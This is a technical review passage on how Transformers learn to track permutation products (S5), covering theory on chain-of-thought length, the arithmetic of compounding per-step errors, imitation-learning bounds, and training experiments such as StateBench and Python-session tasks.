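Forner and colleagues report that models trained on lists of 5 to 20 permutations learned the task fully, but they report no tests on longer lists. The design suggests why longer lists would cause errors. With ten permutations in the prompt, the one the model needs is always ten tokens back. If the prompt had twelve, a head that had learned this distance would fetch the third permutation at the first step instead of the first, so the written states would be wrong even if all the matrices were perfect.

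### Learning a chain that extends to longer lists

How far a model can extend a learned chain of thought beyond its training length depends partly on the group of operations it tracks. Huang, Wen, Singh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can teach a one-layer Transformer to track states by writing them out. If exactly one operation leads from any state to any other, as with rotations of a ring, the model can generalize to much longer lists of operations than it was trained on. With the full set of permutations, several operations can produce the same change of state. For example, when a model tracks one item among five, 24 of the 120 permutations move it from position 1 to position 3. Because these distractors dilute attention, the guarantee covers only a constant multiple of the training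 length.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) found a more general limit in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They studied chains expressible in C-RASP, a formal language theorists use to predict length generalization. With a finite vocabulary and standard position encodings, such chains solve only problems in TC0. A Transformer can express a chain for S5 at every length, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, this theory doesn't guarantee that it can learn one from short examples and extend it to longer inputs. The result assumes an idealized model of training, so it doesn't rule out success in practice.

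Their two-part remedy uses *signposts*, unique labels that mark places in the input and reappear in the chain, so attention can match a label instead of counting positions. The vocabulary of labels has to grow with the input. Kraus and colleagues point out that the guarantee by Huang and colleagues also relies on a growing set of labels for the steps.

The second part, a *value-change encoding*, records the old value along with the new one. If position 3 holds C, then A, then E, the log contains C→A and A→E. If the starting value counts as an arrival, the current value is the one with one more arrival than departures, so the model can find it by counting instead of searching for the latest entry. In experiments with small Transformers trained on S5, signposts alone extended accurate tracking to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved it further.

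### How much a model must write

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the length of any chain that solves S5 must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. The result applies to transformers with *unique hard attention*, where each attention head reads only the position with the highest score.

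The proof begins by fixing some of the shuffles so that the attention heads attend to them. Each vector in the network then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining free shuffles, and fixing those as well determines a written token. If the chain grew more slowly than the list, this process could determine every written token, including the answer, while leaving many shuffles free. But changing any single shuffle changes the product, so the answer cannot be determined while any shuffle is free.

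A bound of this kind still allows a model to skip a fixed share of the states. Amiri and colleagues tested this on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits, training models to write only every k-th running parity. The models succeeded for k up to about 3. Replacing the intermediate parities with dots helped much less, because a dot is the same for every input and so can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Under unique hard attention, the number of dots needed to solve parity grows faster than any fixed power of the input length.

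Other kinds of attention may need shorter chains. A transformer with averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision needs no chain for S3. For S5, a theorem by Li, Liu and colleagues shows that if the width of the model's vectors can grow as a fixed power of n, the model can evaluate a constant-depth threshold circuit for each token it writes. Such a circuit can store the products of all sequences of log₂ n permutations, so a chain of roughly n/log n tokens is enough. The construction is hardly practical, since a list of 1,024 permutations would need a table with about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any realistic model could learn a chain of sublinear length for problems like parity.

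### Trading depth for text

A model with spare layers can compose several shuffles internally and write fewer states. Suppose it writes only every k-th state. The product of each block of k shuffles does not depend on anything the model has written, so it can compute all the blocks in parallel while reading the prompt. With the associative scan this takes log₂ k rounds, and one more round combines a block with the last written state. For n shuffles,

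rounds = log₂ k + 1, and states written = n/k.

The eight permutations from the earlier scan show how this works for k = 2. One round gives the products of the four pairs: 32514, 23145, 14523 and 32451. The model writes the first of these, and then needs one composition for each further state: 13524, 15342 and finally 31452. It writes four states instead of eight. For a list of 1,024 shuffles, the options include:

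| Shuffles per written state | Rounds inside the model | States written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2 | 512 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 |
| 16 | 5 | 64 |
| 64 | 7 | 16 |

Each extra round halves the length of the text. With ten rounds, the model could give the final product directly, without writing the chain. But at any fixed depth k has a maximum, so the text still grows in proportion to the length of the list. The calculation is also in rounds rather than layers, and a trained model may never learn to compose blocks.

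### What the proofs assume

The proofs simplify how a chain of thought ends. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that its chain-of-thought models receive the number of intermediate tokens in advance, whereas a language model has to determine when it has processed the last shuffle.

The most important assumption is that every written step is correct. In the inductive proof for regular languages, each new state is correct because the previous one was. A trained model has some chance of error at every step, and later correct steps do not repair an error, because applying the same permutation to two different arrangements always leaves them different. Lee observed this in a system that reads shuffles with a language model and composes them exactly in an external register. In one test sequence, the model misread only shuffle 278, and the state was wrong at every position from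 there through the final shuffle, number 43,687.

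## The arithmetic of compounding errors

A model with even a small chance of error at each step will eventually make a mistake, and a short formula gives the expected number of steps before it does.

### From one step to many

Let p be a model's *per-step accuracy*, the share of steps it does correctly, whether or not the state before the step was right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t.

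The *horizon length* H is the number of steps at which the chance of a run without any error falls below a set level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, find it by setting p^t equal to s and solving for t:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and an accuracy close to 1, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

| Per-step accuracy | Horizon length at s = 0.5 | Horizon length at s = 0.9 |
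|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10.5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A small gain in accuracy adds far more steps to the horizon when accuracy is already high. At s = 0.5, raising accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 624 steps, while an equal gain from 0.9 to 0.909 adds less than one. Sinha and colleagues calculate the slope of the horizon with respect to accuracy, which is about 0.69/(1 − p)² near p = 1. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the next small gain in accuracy add about a hundred times as many steps.

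Short tests barely show these differences. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.999 gets a perfect score on 100 single steps about 90% of the time, and a model with 0.9999 does so 99% of the time, although the second model's horizon is ten times as long.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. If a model writes five letters for each state and gets each letter right with probability 0.999, its accuracy per state is 0.999⁵, or about 0.995, and its horizon is 139 shuffles instead of 693.

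### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

The computer scientist Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from this arithmetic in a March 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An *autoregressive* model generates each token from the ones before it. If each token has some chance e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. Training can reduce e but cannot eliminate it, so LeCun favours models that do not generate text autoregressively. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

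Sinha and colleagues read the same formula optimistically, because halving the error rate is enough to double the horizon. Successive models with single-step accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% seem to be levelling off, but their horizons are 69, 138 and 277 steps. Sinha and colleagues compare this with a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete was doubling every seven months.

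The two readings are compatible because LeCun keeps the model fixed and lengthens the task, whereas Sinha and colleagues keep the success rate fixed and improve the model. The formula does not predict how hard each further halving of the error rate will be.

### Why permutations are unforgiving

The formula p^t gives the chance of a run with no errors, but a model could still get the final state right after making an error. This rarely happens with shuffles, because permutations are reversible and only a second error can undo the first.

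To see how rare this is, suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, and an error is equally likely to produce any of the 119 states other than the correct result of that step. Let q_t be the chance that the state is right after t steps. Then

q_t = (1 − e)·q_{t−1} + (e/119)·(1 − q_{t−1}).

The first term covers runs that were right and stayed right. The second covers runs that were wrong and hit the one error in 119 that restores the true state. Subtracting 1/120 from both sides turns this into

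q_t − 1/120 = (1 − 120e/119)·(q_{t−1} − 1/120),

and since the starting state is right (q_0 = 1),

q_t = 1/120 + (119/120)·(1 − 120e/119)^t.

With e = 0.01 and t = 100, the final state is right 36.8% of the time, compared with 36.6% for p^t. The difference of 0.2 percentage points comes from later errors that happen to cancel earlier ones. Such cancellations are somewhat more common if errors resemble one another. If every error were one extra swap, drawn at random from the ten possible swaps, the final state would be right 38.5% of the time.

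*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) proves a more general result. If a model applies a function repeatedly with error rate ε, and its chance of recovering the right value from a wrong one is at most c per step, its long-run success rate cannot exceed c/(c + ε). Setting c to ε/119 gives 1/120, the success rate of random guessing among the 120 states.

Errors do much less harm when each step overwrites an old value. Suppose each step writes a new value into one of five variables, chosen at random, and the model gets the write wrong 1% of the time. A wrong value lasts only until the next write to the same variable, on average five steps later. Once the program has written to every variable, each value depends only on the latest write to it, so all five are right with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, whether the program has 100 steps or 100,000.

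The difference is even clearer in the expected number of wrong states along the way, again with an error rate of 1%:

| Steps in the list | Steps the model gets wrong | Wrong states with shuffles | Wrong states with overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 894 | 49 |

Going from 10 shuffles to 100 multiplies the number of wrong states by about 70, which is close to quadratic growth. A longer list has more chances for an error, and each error makes more of the later states wrong. Beyond a few hundred shuffles, the growth becomes linear because almost every new state is wrong.

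Dziri and colleagues looked for inherited errors, meaning results that a model calculated correctly from wrong inputs, in written-out multiplications, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. In GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3, these were usually more common than errors the model made when calculating from correct inputs.

### Hazard and survival

The plot of p^t against length is a *survival curve*, which shows the share of runs that are still free of errors. The *hazard* is the chance of an error at a given step in a run that has had none so far. With a constant hazard of 1%, 90% of runs are still error-free after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. An accuracy curve that falls with length is therefore no evidence that the model gets worse at later steps.

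*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) makes this point and measures hazards instead. Another check is to plot the logarithm of the survival rate, which is a straight line if the hazard is constant and bends downwards if the hazard rises.

A rising hazard shortens the horizon. If the chance of an error starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.01 percentage points per step, the horizon at s = 0.5 is about 108 steps, compared with 693 at a constant 0.1%.

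But the hazard can also rise because the steps become harder. Serval had Qwen3-8B process 400 records and mark which ones had appeared earlier. The hazard for this judgement rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The model missed many repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which could occur only late in the list, but it did not start missing more of the repeats from 5 or 40 steps back. It also began to mark new records as repeats. In a list of shuffles, every operation is equally hard to apply, though the right one may be harder to find in a longer text.

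Per-step accuracy differs from one minus the hazard because it also counts steps in runs that already contain an error. Sinha and colleagues found that per-step accuracy fell over long runs, partly because of *self-conditioning*, a rise in a model's error rate when its context contains its own earlier errors. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps in a clean run and on 5% after its first error. After 100 steps, 63.4% of runs contain an error, so per-step accuracy has dropped from 99% to 96.5%. The hazard is still 1%, and 36.6% of runs are still free of errors, as p^t predicts.

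The horizon depends only on the first error, so self-conditioning alone cannot shorten it. On a shuffle task, self-conditioning also hardly changes the accuracy of the final state, because a run with one error has almost certainly failed already. It matters more on tasks where a model can recover from an error.

### When errors share a cause

Errors are not independent if some runs are harder than others, perhaps because of an awkwardly worded prompt. Suppose half of all runs have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 2%. The average is 1.05%, for which the formula predicts that 35% of runs survive 100 steps. In fact, 52% survive, because the errors are concentrated in the half with the higher error rate. Differences between runs can only raise survival above the formula's prediction, since the average of p^t is never less than the average p raised to the power t.

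The measured hazard also falls in this example, from 1.05% at the first step to 0.34% after 100 steps, because most of the weaker runs have already failed. No run has become more reliable. In the same way, averaging over many runs can hide a rise in the hazard of individual runs.

Voting, or taking the most common answer from repeated attempts at the same list, helps if errors are independent between attempts. In the 120-state model with e = 0.01, an attempt at 100 shuffles gives the true state 36.8% of the time and each wrong state about 0.5% of the time, so a vote among a few dozen attempts is almost always right. At 1,000 shuffles, the true state is only 0.004 percentage points more likely than each wrong one, so voting would need tens of millions of attempts to identify it.

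Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. On a running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote at each turn improved the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only slightly.

### If the model can correct itself

The assumption that errors are permanent has the largest effect on the formula. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing it against a model with two states, on track and off track, where each step has a chance e of going off track and a chance r of getting back on. The long-run success rate is then r/(r + e). With an error rate of 1%, it levels off at 91% if the chance of repair is 10%, and at 50% if the chance of repair is 1%. Miranda hypothesizes that systems with an external checker, such as one that verifies each step of a proof, behave more like this model.

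Other work instead treats errors as permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of distance between the generated and correct sequences in which later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first mistake, even if the model later corrects it.

Such strict scoring can understate how often the final answer is right. Dziri and colleagues found that when models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. They suspect the models had memorized some of the products.

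In an online discussion titled *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant grants that an error can take a model outside the kind of text it was trained on, but disputes that the text after it must be incoherent or false. This objection is reasonable for essays, but on a shuffle task, a coherent continuation from a wrong state is still wrong. To recover, the model has to return to an earlier correct state, or to the prompt, and redo the steps from there. The prompt still contains every shuffle, so the information is available, but a chain that only applies the next shuffle to the last written state does not use it to correct the error.

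### When only some tokens are critical

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the formula treats all tokens alike. In their *two-rate model*, only k of the n tokens in a text are critical, with an error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates. The accumulated error then depends on how fast k grows. The table assumes an error rate of 1% for critical tokens and zero for the rest.

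| Number of critical tokens | Text of 100 tokens | Text of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| always 20 | 82% | 82% |
| log₂ n | 94% | 87% |
| √n | 90% | 37% |
| n/10 | 90% | 0.004% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, as in the first three rows, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of key decisions. They acknowledge that no one has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, so the predicted curves are not fitted to data. A 9% share at one length doesn't support the hypothesis by itself, because k could also be a constant share of n, as in the last row.

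A written chain of shuffles belongs in the last row. Errors in step numbers and punctuation may be harmless, but every line contains a new state, and one wrong letter spoils all the states that follow, even if the model only had to copy that letter because the shuffle left the cup in place. The number of critical tokens therefore grows in proportion to the number of shuffles, and the decay is still exponential. Writing only every fourth state would reduce the number of critical tokens by a constant factor but make each step harder.

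### Learning from correct examples only

Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a learner trained only on an expert's driving may drift towards the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow, and then make more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier theorem that a learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own.

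They also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

The shuffle calculation gives this result with two states instead of 120, for example when a model writes a running parity and each error flips it. For small ε, the result is approximately T²ε/2.

The growth is linear only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved a bound of uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most wrong states that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. For overwrites, a mistake causes about five wrong states on average. For shuffles, an expert who applies the next shuffle to the last written state never gets back to the right one after a mistake, so u can be as large as T, but an expert who recomputes the state from the prompt recovers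 at once.

Their algorithm, DAgger, creates training data for such recoveries. It lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds these examples to the training set and trains again.

In text generation, *exposure bias* is the mismatch between training, where the model reads correct text up to the current word, and generation, where it reads its own words. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) discusses a remedy that replaces some of the correct words in the training input with the model's predictions. The paper points out that the targets still come from the correct sentence, even when the model's words no longer line up with it. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

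A chain of shuffles would have a similar problem. If the last written state is wrong and the training target is the true next state, applying the listed shuffle to the written state does not produce the target. The model could reach the target only by going back to the prompt.

### How error grows with length

Quadratic growth can be avoided in many cases. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective of language models. They assumed that one of the models available to the learner matches the expert exactly. The table shows how the worst-case number of demonstrations needed to keep the total error below a fixed level grows with length.

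| Learner and expert | Score for the whole run | Score added up over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights at every step, deterministic expert | no growth | linear |
| Separate weights for each step, deterministic expert | linear | quadratic |
| Same weights at every step, random expert | no growth | quadratic |

Written chains of shuffles fall in the first row because a Transformer uses the same weights at every position and each state has only one correct successor. The proof bounds the chance that a run departs from the expert at any step, so it holds even though a shuffle error is permanent. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on their length.

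This is consistent with the older T²ε bound, which assumes a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, so longer demonstrations provide more steps to learn from. When the training runs are t steps long, the error rate per step falls roughly as 1/t, which keeps p^t about constant. However, this compares models that were each trained at their test length, so a model trained on lists of 20 shuffles gets no such benefit when it runs for 2,000.

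*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that a learner that sees only final answers can also avoid rapid growth in mistakes. Under mild conditions, the number of mistakes it makes before identifying the rule that generates each token grows at most logarithmically with the number of generated tokens.

Compounding is worse if no available model matches the expert, for example because the network is too small. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model's error over whole sequences with that of the best available model. It proves that for any training objective that sums a loss over individual tokens, the ratio of the first error to the second can grow at least in proportion to the sequence length H. In principle a learner could keep the ratio constant,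 but the known method is computationally impractical.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen even without exposure bias. One sequence in H consists entirely of ones, and all the others are fair coin flips. A single parameter between 0 and 1 governs the model's predictions for both kinds. At 0, the model describes the coin flips perfectly and fails only on the rare sequences. But each rare sequence contributes H badly predicted tokens to the loss, so training moves the parameter to 1. With H = 10,000, the model then produces about 25 extra ones in every ordinary sequence. Its error is of order H times the best achievable, even with unlimited data.

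Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the worst-case ratio to the order of √H for a class of linear models with two possible tokens. They also proved that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from this class can do better at every model size, assuming that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomized algorithms. These linear models use fixed features, whereas a Transformer learns its own, so the √H limit does not directly apply to Transformers trained on shuffles.

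## Experiments that train Transformers on permutation products

The proofs do not show which weights training produces. To study this, researchers usually train a small Transformer from scratch on lists of operations. They therefore know every example the model has seen, and can change the depth, length or labels while keeping everything else the same.

### Depth and list length

Merrill and colleagues used this method in 2024 to measure how many more layers a model needs as the list gets longer. They compared three groups with 60 elements each, so every model had to learn a 3,600-entry multiplication table, and only the pattern within the table differed.

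| Group | A device with the same states | Does order matter? | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | the minute hand of a clock | no | yes |
| A4 × Z5 | four cups under even permutations, plus a dial with five positions | yes | yes |
| A5 | five cups under even permutations | yes | no |

The models read one token per operation, and the label at each position was the product of the operations so far. For each list length, Merrill and colleagues recorded the fewest layers a model needed to predict every label correctly in more than 90% of unseen lists.

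For A4 × Z5 and A5, Transformers needed more layers as the lists grew. This is expected for A5, because an associative scan needs one more round each time the length doubles.

The scoring may account for some of the growth. If errors at different positions are independent, a model must get 99.5% of labels right to pass at length 20 and 99.9% to pass at length 100. But single-layer recurrent networks passed the same test at every list length, so strict scoring can't be the main reason.

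A4 × Z5 is solvable, so the TC0 argument does not explain why the depth grew for this group. Merrill and colleagues suggested that transformers may be unable to solve some problems in TC0, including this one, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but transformers rarely learn it in training.

Later theory supports the second explanation. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that covers every solvable group. For A4 × Z5, the problem breaks down into one count modulo 3, two modulo 2 and one modulo 5, which four stacked eight-layer blocks (32 layers) can compute at any input length. The construction assumes averaging hard attention with logarithmic precision, so it doesn't settle the question for softmax attention.

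For a model trained on short lists, a constant-depth solution might also have little advantage over a scan, even if the model's weights could express it. A scan over 16 operations takes four rounds, which may fit into far fewer than 32 layers.

The measured depth is the smallest at which training succeeded, which may be more than the task requires. A better training method could lower the whole curve without contradicting any theorem.

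### From 256 updates to 64,000

The StateBench experiments test whether Transformers that are accurate at one problem length have learned a rule that works at others. The models have 275 million parameters and were trained on problems with 8 to 256 updates, then tested on problems with up to 64,000, 250 times the longest in training. Each model started from random weights and was trained on the amount of data that a standard scaling rule recommends for its size. One version used rotary position embeddings, and the other had no position embeddings.

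The StateBench paper derives its four levels of difficulty from the same source problems, which mix swaps with between 1 and 64 overwrites. Suppose x holds 2, y holds 7, and a swap would copy 7 into x. In the overwrite version, the line becomes `x = 7`, and in the self-increment version it becomes `x = x + 5`. In the write-once version, every update repeats the variable's initial value. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same update positions, so a difference in accuracy should come from the kind of update.

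At the lengths seen in training, the Transformers learned the write-once and overwrite problems well but never fully learned the swap problems. Models without position embeddings got worse as soon as problems exceeded 256 updates. Those with rotary embeddings maintained their performance up to roughly ten times the training length before declining.

This decline affected even the write-once problems. In these, any earlier line that mentions x gives its value, so the model has nothing to track, and in theory softmax attention with fixed precision can solve them at every length. The decline must therefore have a cause other than a lack of sequential depth, probably the way attention behaves in a text much longer than any in training. A drop in accuracy beyond the training length is thus weak evidence about permutations unless the same model does well on an easier task at that length.

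The failure on swap problems within the training range is more informative, although some of these problems are easier than their label implies. The test problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and swaps among two or four variables generate only solvable groups. Each swap also takes three updates, because it first copies one value into a temporary variable. A problem with 256 updates therefore contains at most 85 complete swaps.

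In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) report that their network, which is not a Transformer, trained on strings of at most 40 permutations and tracked strings of 1,000 exactly. The Transformers they compared it with tracked none of the longer strings exactly, but could still have gotten many states right. If the score requires every state to be right, a model that gets 99% of states right, with independent errors, would pass on about four strings of this length in 100,000.

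### Training a model to predict its own next state

One explanation for poor length generalization is that a Transformer doesn't need to keep a state. It can attend to the whole list at every position, so training can produce a shortcut that fits the training lengths. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) include the shortcuts described by Liu and colleagues among solutions that fit the training data but generalize poorly.

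As a remedy, Teoh and colleagues add a second task during training. At position t, the Transformer's last layer produces a vector h_t, from which the model predicts the next token. A small extra network receives h_t and the actual next token and predicts h_{t+1}, the vector the Transformer produces one position later. The training loss penalizes the difference between the predicted and real h_{t+1}. They treat the real h_{t+1} as a fixed target, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by making all its vectors alike.

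The small network can also apply its prediction repeatedly to cover several future tokens without running the Transformer again. Another loss term penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities given by each predicted vector and those given by the real one. The Transformer can run without the small network at test time.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model meets both goals perfectly, h_t is a *belief state*, which contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because h_t gives the probabilities of the next token, h_t and that token together give h_{t+1}, and these two steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that h_t is a belief state.

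For five cups, the belief state is the current arrangement. Two lists of shuffles that both lead to CBEDA are interchangeable from then on, so an ideal model could give them the same vector.

This suggests that the method would help most with permutations when the text reveals the state only now and then, because the extra task still provides a target at every position in between. It should help less when every position has the full state as its label, since an accurate model predicts that label from h_t and so must already have the state there.

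The small network updates its prediction one step at a time, but it only affects training and does not make the Transformer deeper. The Transformer must still compute h_t in a single pass, so the conditional TC0 limit on S5 still applies. The theorem also assumes success on the training data and gives no guarantee for longer sequences. Teoh and colleagues expect better generalization because simple explanations tend to generalize better, and they report gains over standard training in world modelling, reasoning, planning and language modelling.

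### The number of examples a Transformer needs

A model that needs millions of examples to learn a short task is unlikely to learn it from ordinary text. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used more than 200,000 training runs to measure N*, the smallest training set from which a model learns the task. For each candidate size, they trained up to 15 models, with three learning rates and five random seeds, and counted the size as sufficient if any model's validation loss fell below 0.0001. No run exceeded 250,000 steps of 64 lists each, which caps N* at 16 million.

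Most of the results concern sums modulo m, which are simpler than permutations because order doesn't matter. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and a modulus of 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. With a modulus of 2, the task is parity. The Transformer had six layers and was trained on lists ranging from two numbers to a maximum length. The table gives N* for three formats.

| Task | Longest list | Sums written out after the list | Label at each input position | Final answer only |
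|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 10 | 198 | 313 | 549 |
| Parity | 20 | 744 | 2,000 | not learned |
| Parity | 30 | 1,000 | 11,700 | not learned |
| Sum modulo 5 | 5 | 148 | 671 | 2,600 |
| Sum modulo 5 | 20 | 1,700 | 2,000,000 | not learned |
| Sum modulo 5 | 30 | 1,700 | not learned | not learned |

The targets in both middle columns are the same running sums, but a model can read the previous sum only if it writes the sums out. For the sum modulo 5 with lists of up to 20 numbers, the second format requires about 1,200 times as many lists. The paper describes this difference as an order of magnitude, which understates the figures in its table.

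A comparison with a two-layer Transformer confirms that writing out the sums substitutes for depth. For parity with up to 30 bits, the two-layer model needed 1,100 lists when it wrote out the sums, almost the same as the six-layer model's 1,000. With labels at the input positions, it needed 363,800 lists, compared with 11,700 for the six-layer model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the low validation losses for written-out sums with *teacher forcing*, which replaces the model's own output with the correct text before the model continues. The losses therefore measure single steps taken from correct earlier sums. A model that writes its own sums also has to continue from its own mistakes, although a loss as low as 0.0001 means it makes few of them on lists of this length.

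#### Little sharing between lengths

If a model had learned one update rule, examples of one length would help it with every other. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a single model trained on all lengths from 2 to L with separate models for each length. Their *sharing factor* is

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint,

where N*_n is the number of examples needed for length n alone and N*_joint is the number needed for all lengths together. A value well above 1 means that the lengths share a mechanism. For sums modulo 5 with L up to 10, the Transformers' values were close to 1 or below it in every format. When the model wrote the sums out, κ was 0.28, so training one model for all lengths took about 3.6 times as many lists as training separate models.

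Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that Transformers learn a separate solution for each length, and that these solutions can interfere with one another. For written-out sums, the reason may be simpler. As in Forner and colleagues' task, attention can learn a fixed distance when every list has the same length, but the model must compute where to attend when lengths vary.

The figures for single lengths fit this explanation. When every list had 30 numbers, 34 lists were enough to learn the sum modulo 5. Those lists contain 1,020 additions, while the addition table has only 25 entries. When the lengths were mixed, learning the same addition took 1,700 lists.

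Labels at the input positions remove this difficulty, since each label sits beside the number it depends on. Even with these labels, the six-layer model needed 2 million lists to learn lengths 2 to 20 together, compared with 9,200 to learn length 20 alone. This is more direct evidence that the model computed the sums differently at different lengths, though the mixture also contains fewer labels per list.

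An experiment with ordered examples supports the same conclusion. The training set included all the shortest lists first, then all the lists one number longer, and so on, so larger training sets contained longer lists. To learn sums modulo 5 for lengths up to 10, the Transformer needed about 2.4 million lists, both with written-out sums and with labels at the input positions. That is close to the total number of lists of two to nine numbers, which is 2,441,400. For parity with written-out sums, it needed 824 lists, and about 816 lists of two to nine bits remain after a fifth are set aside for validation. Apparently the Transformer could not learn length 10 until the training set included lists of nearly or exactly that length. A recurrent network needed only 148 lists for the sum modulo 5.

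On lists twice as long as the longest in training, the Transformers scored at most a few percentage points above chance in every format. Part of this failure may come from the model's design, which follows GPT-2 in learning a separate vector for each position. Training never adjusted the vectors for positions that occur only in the longer lists.

#### From sums to permutations

In an appendix, Ebrahimi and colleagues repeat the sharing test with S5, representing each permutation as a single number, and find the same pattern. Transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, which use rotary position embeddings, also share little between lengths on both tasks. The sample sizes in the table above apply only to addition. The multiplication table of S5 has 14,400 entries, compared with 25 for addition, so a model presumably needs more examples, but the addition results don't show how many more.

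The results for addition still matter for permutations. In theory, a constant number of layers can compute a sum modulo 5, but the six-layer model failed on lists of up to 30 numbers even with a label at every position. Difficulty in learning the solution is therefore a more likely cause than the lack of sequential depth that the conjecture would imply. This fits the theory of sensitivity, which predicts that Transformers have difficulty learning such sums.

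### Permutations as Python sessions

Language models learn from text in which the state appears only occasionally. Siems and colleagues reproduced this condition with Python sessions where print commands reveal part of the state.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained language model, on sessions with 64 commands and five variables. The spacing between reveals ranged from one command to four. When the commands were swaps, the model's accuracy fell rapidly as the spacing increased. When each command could be any permutation of the five variables, the model did not learn the task.

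A rough calculation shows why the spacing matters so much. One can predict the output of `print(p3)` by tracing the item in p3 backwards to an earlier print that revealed the variable holding it. If each print shows a variable chosen at random, each earlier print has a one in five chance of showing the item, so the trace goes back five prints on average. A random swap moves a given item with probability 2/5, and a random permutation moves it with probability 4/5.

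| Commands between reveals | Commands to trace back | Moves, if commands are swaps | Moves, if commands are any permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 16 |

A session with 64 commands and frequent reveals thus amounts to a series of short tracking problems. Nothing shows that the Transformer traces items backwards in this way, but any correct method has to account for the same moves. Arbitrary permutations double the number of moves. They also make each command harder to read, because it can name up to five variables on each side instead of two.

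In a second experiment, Siems and colleagues trained an 18-layer Transformer with about 280 million parameters from scratch. The training sessions used arbitrary permutations and got harder over four stages of 15,000 sessions each.

| Stage | Commands per session | Commands between reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 |

The ratio of commands to reveal spacing is constant, so each session contains about eight reveals and only the distance between them grows. The Transformer did not learn to track the state across five random seeds. A recurrent model trained on the same sessions did, and it also handled longer sessions with sparser reveals, so the training data contained enough information to learn the task.

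Siems and colleagues conclude that Transformers fail even with frequent reveals. Their results support this for arbitrary permutations but not for swaps, where the fine-tuned model could track the state as long as reveals were frequent.

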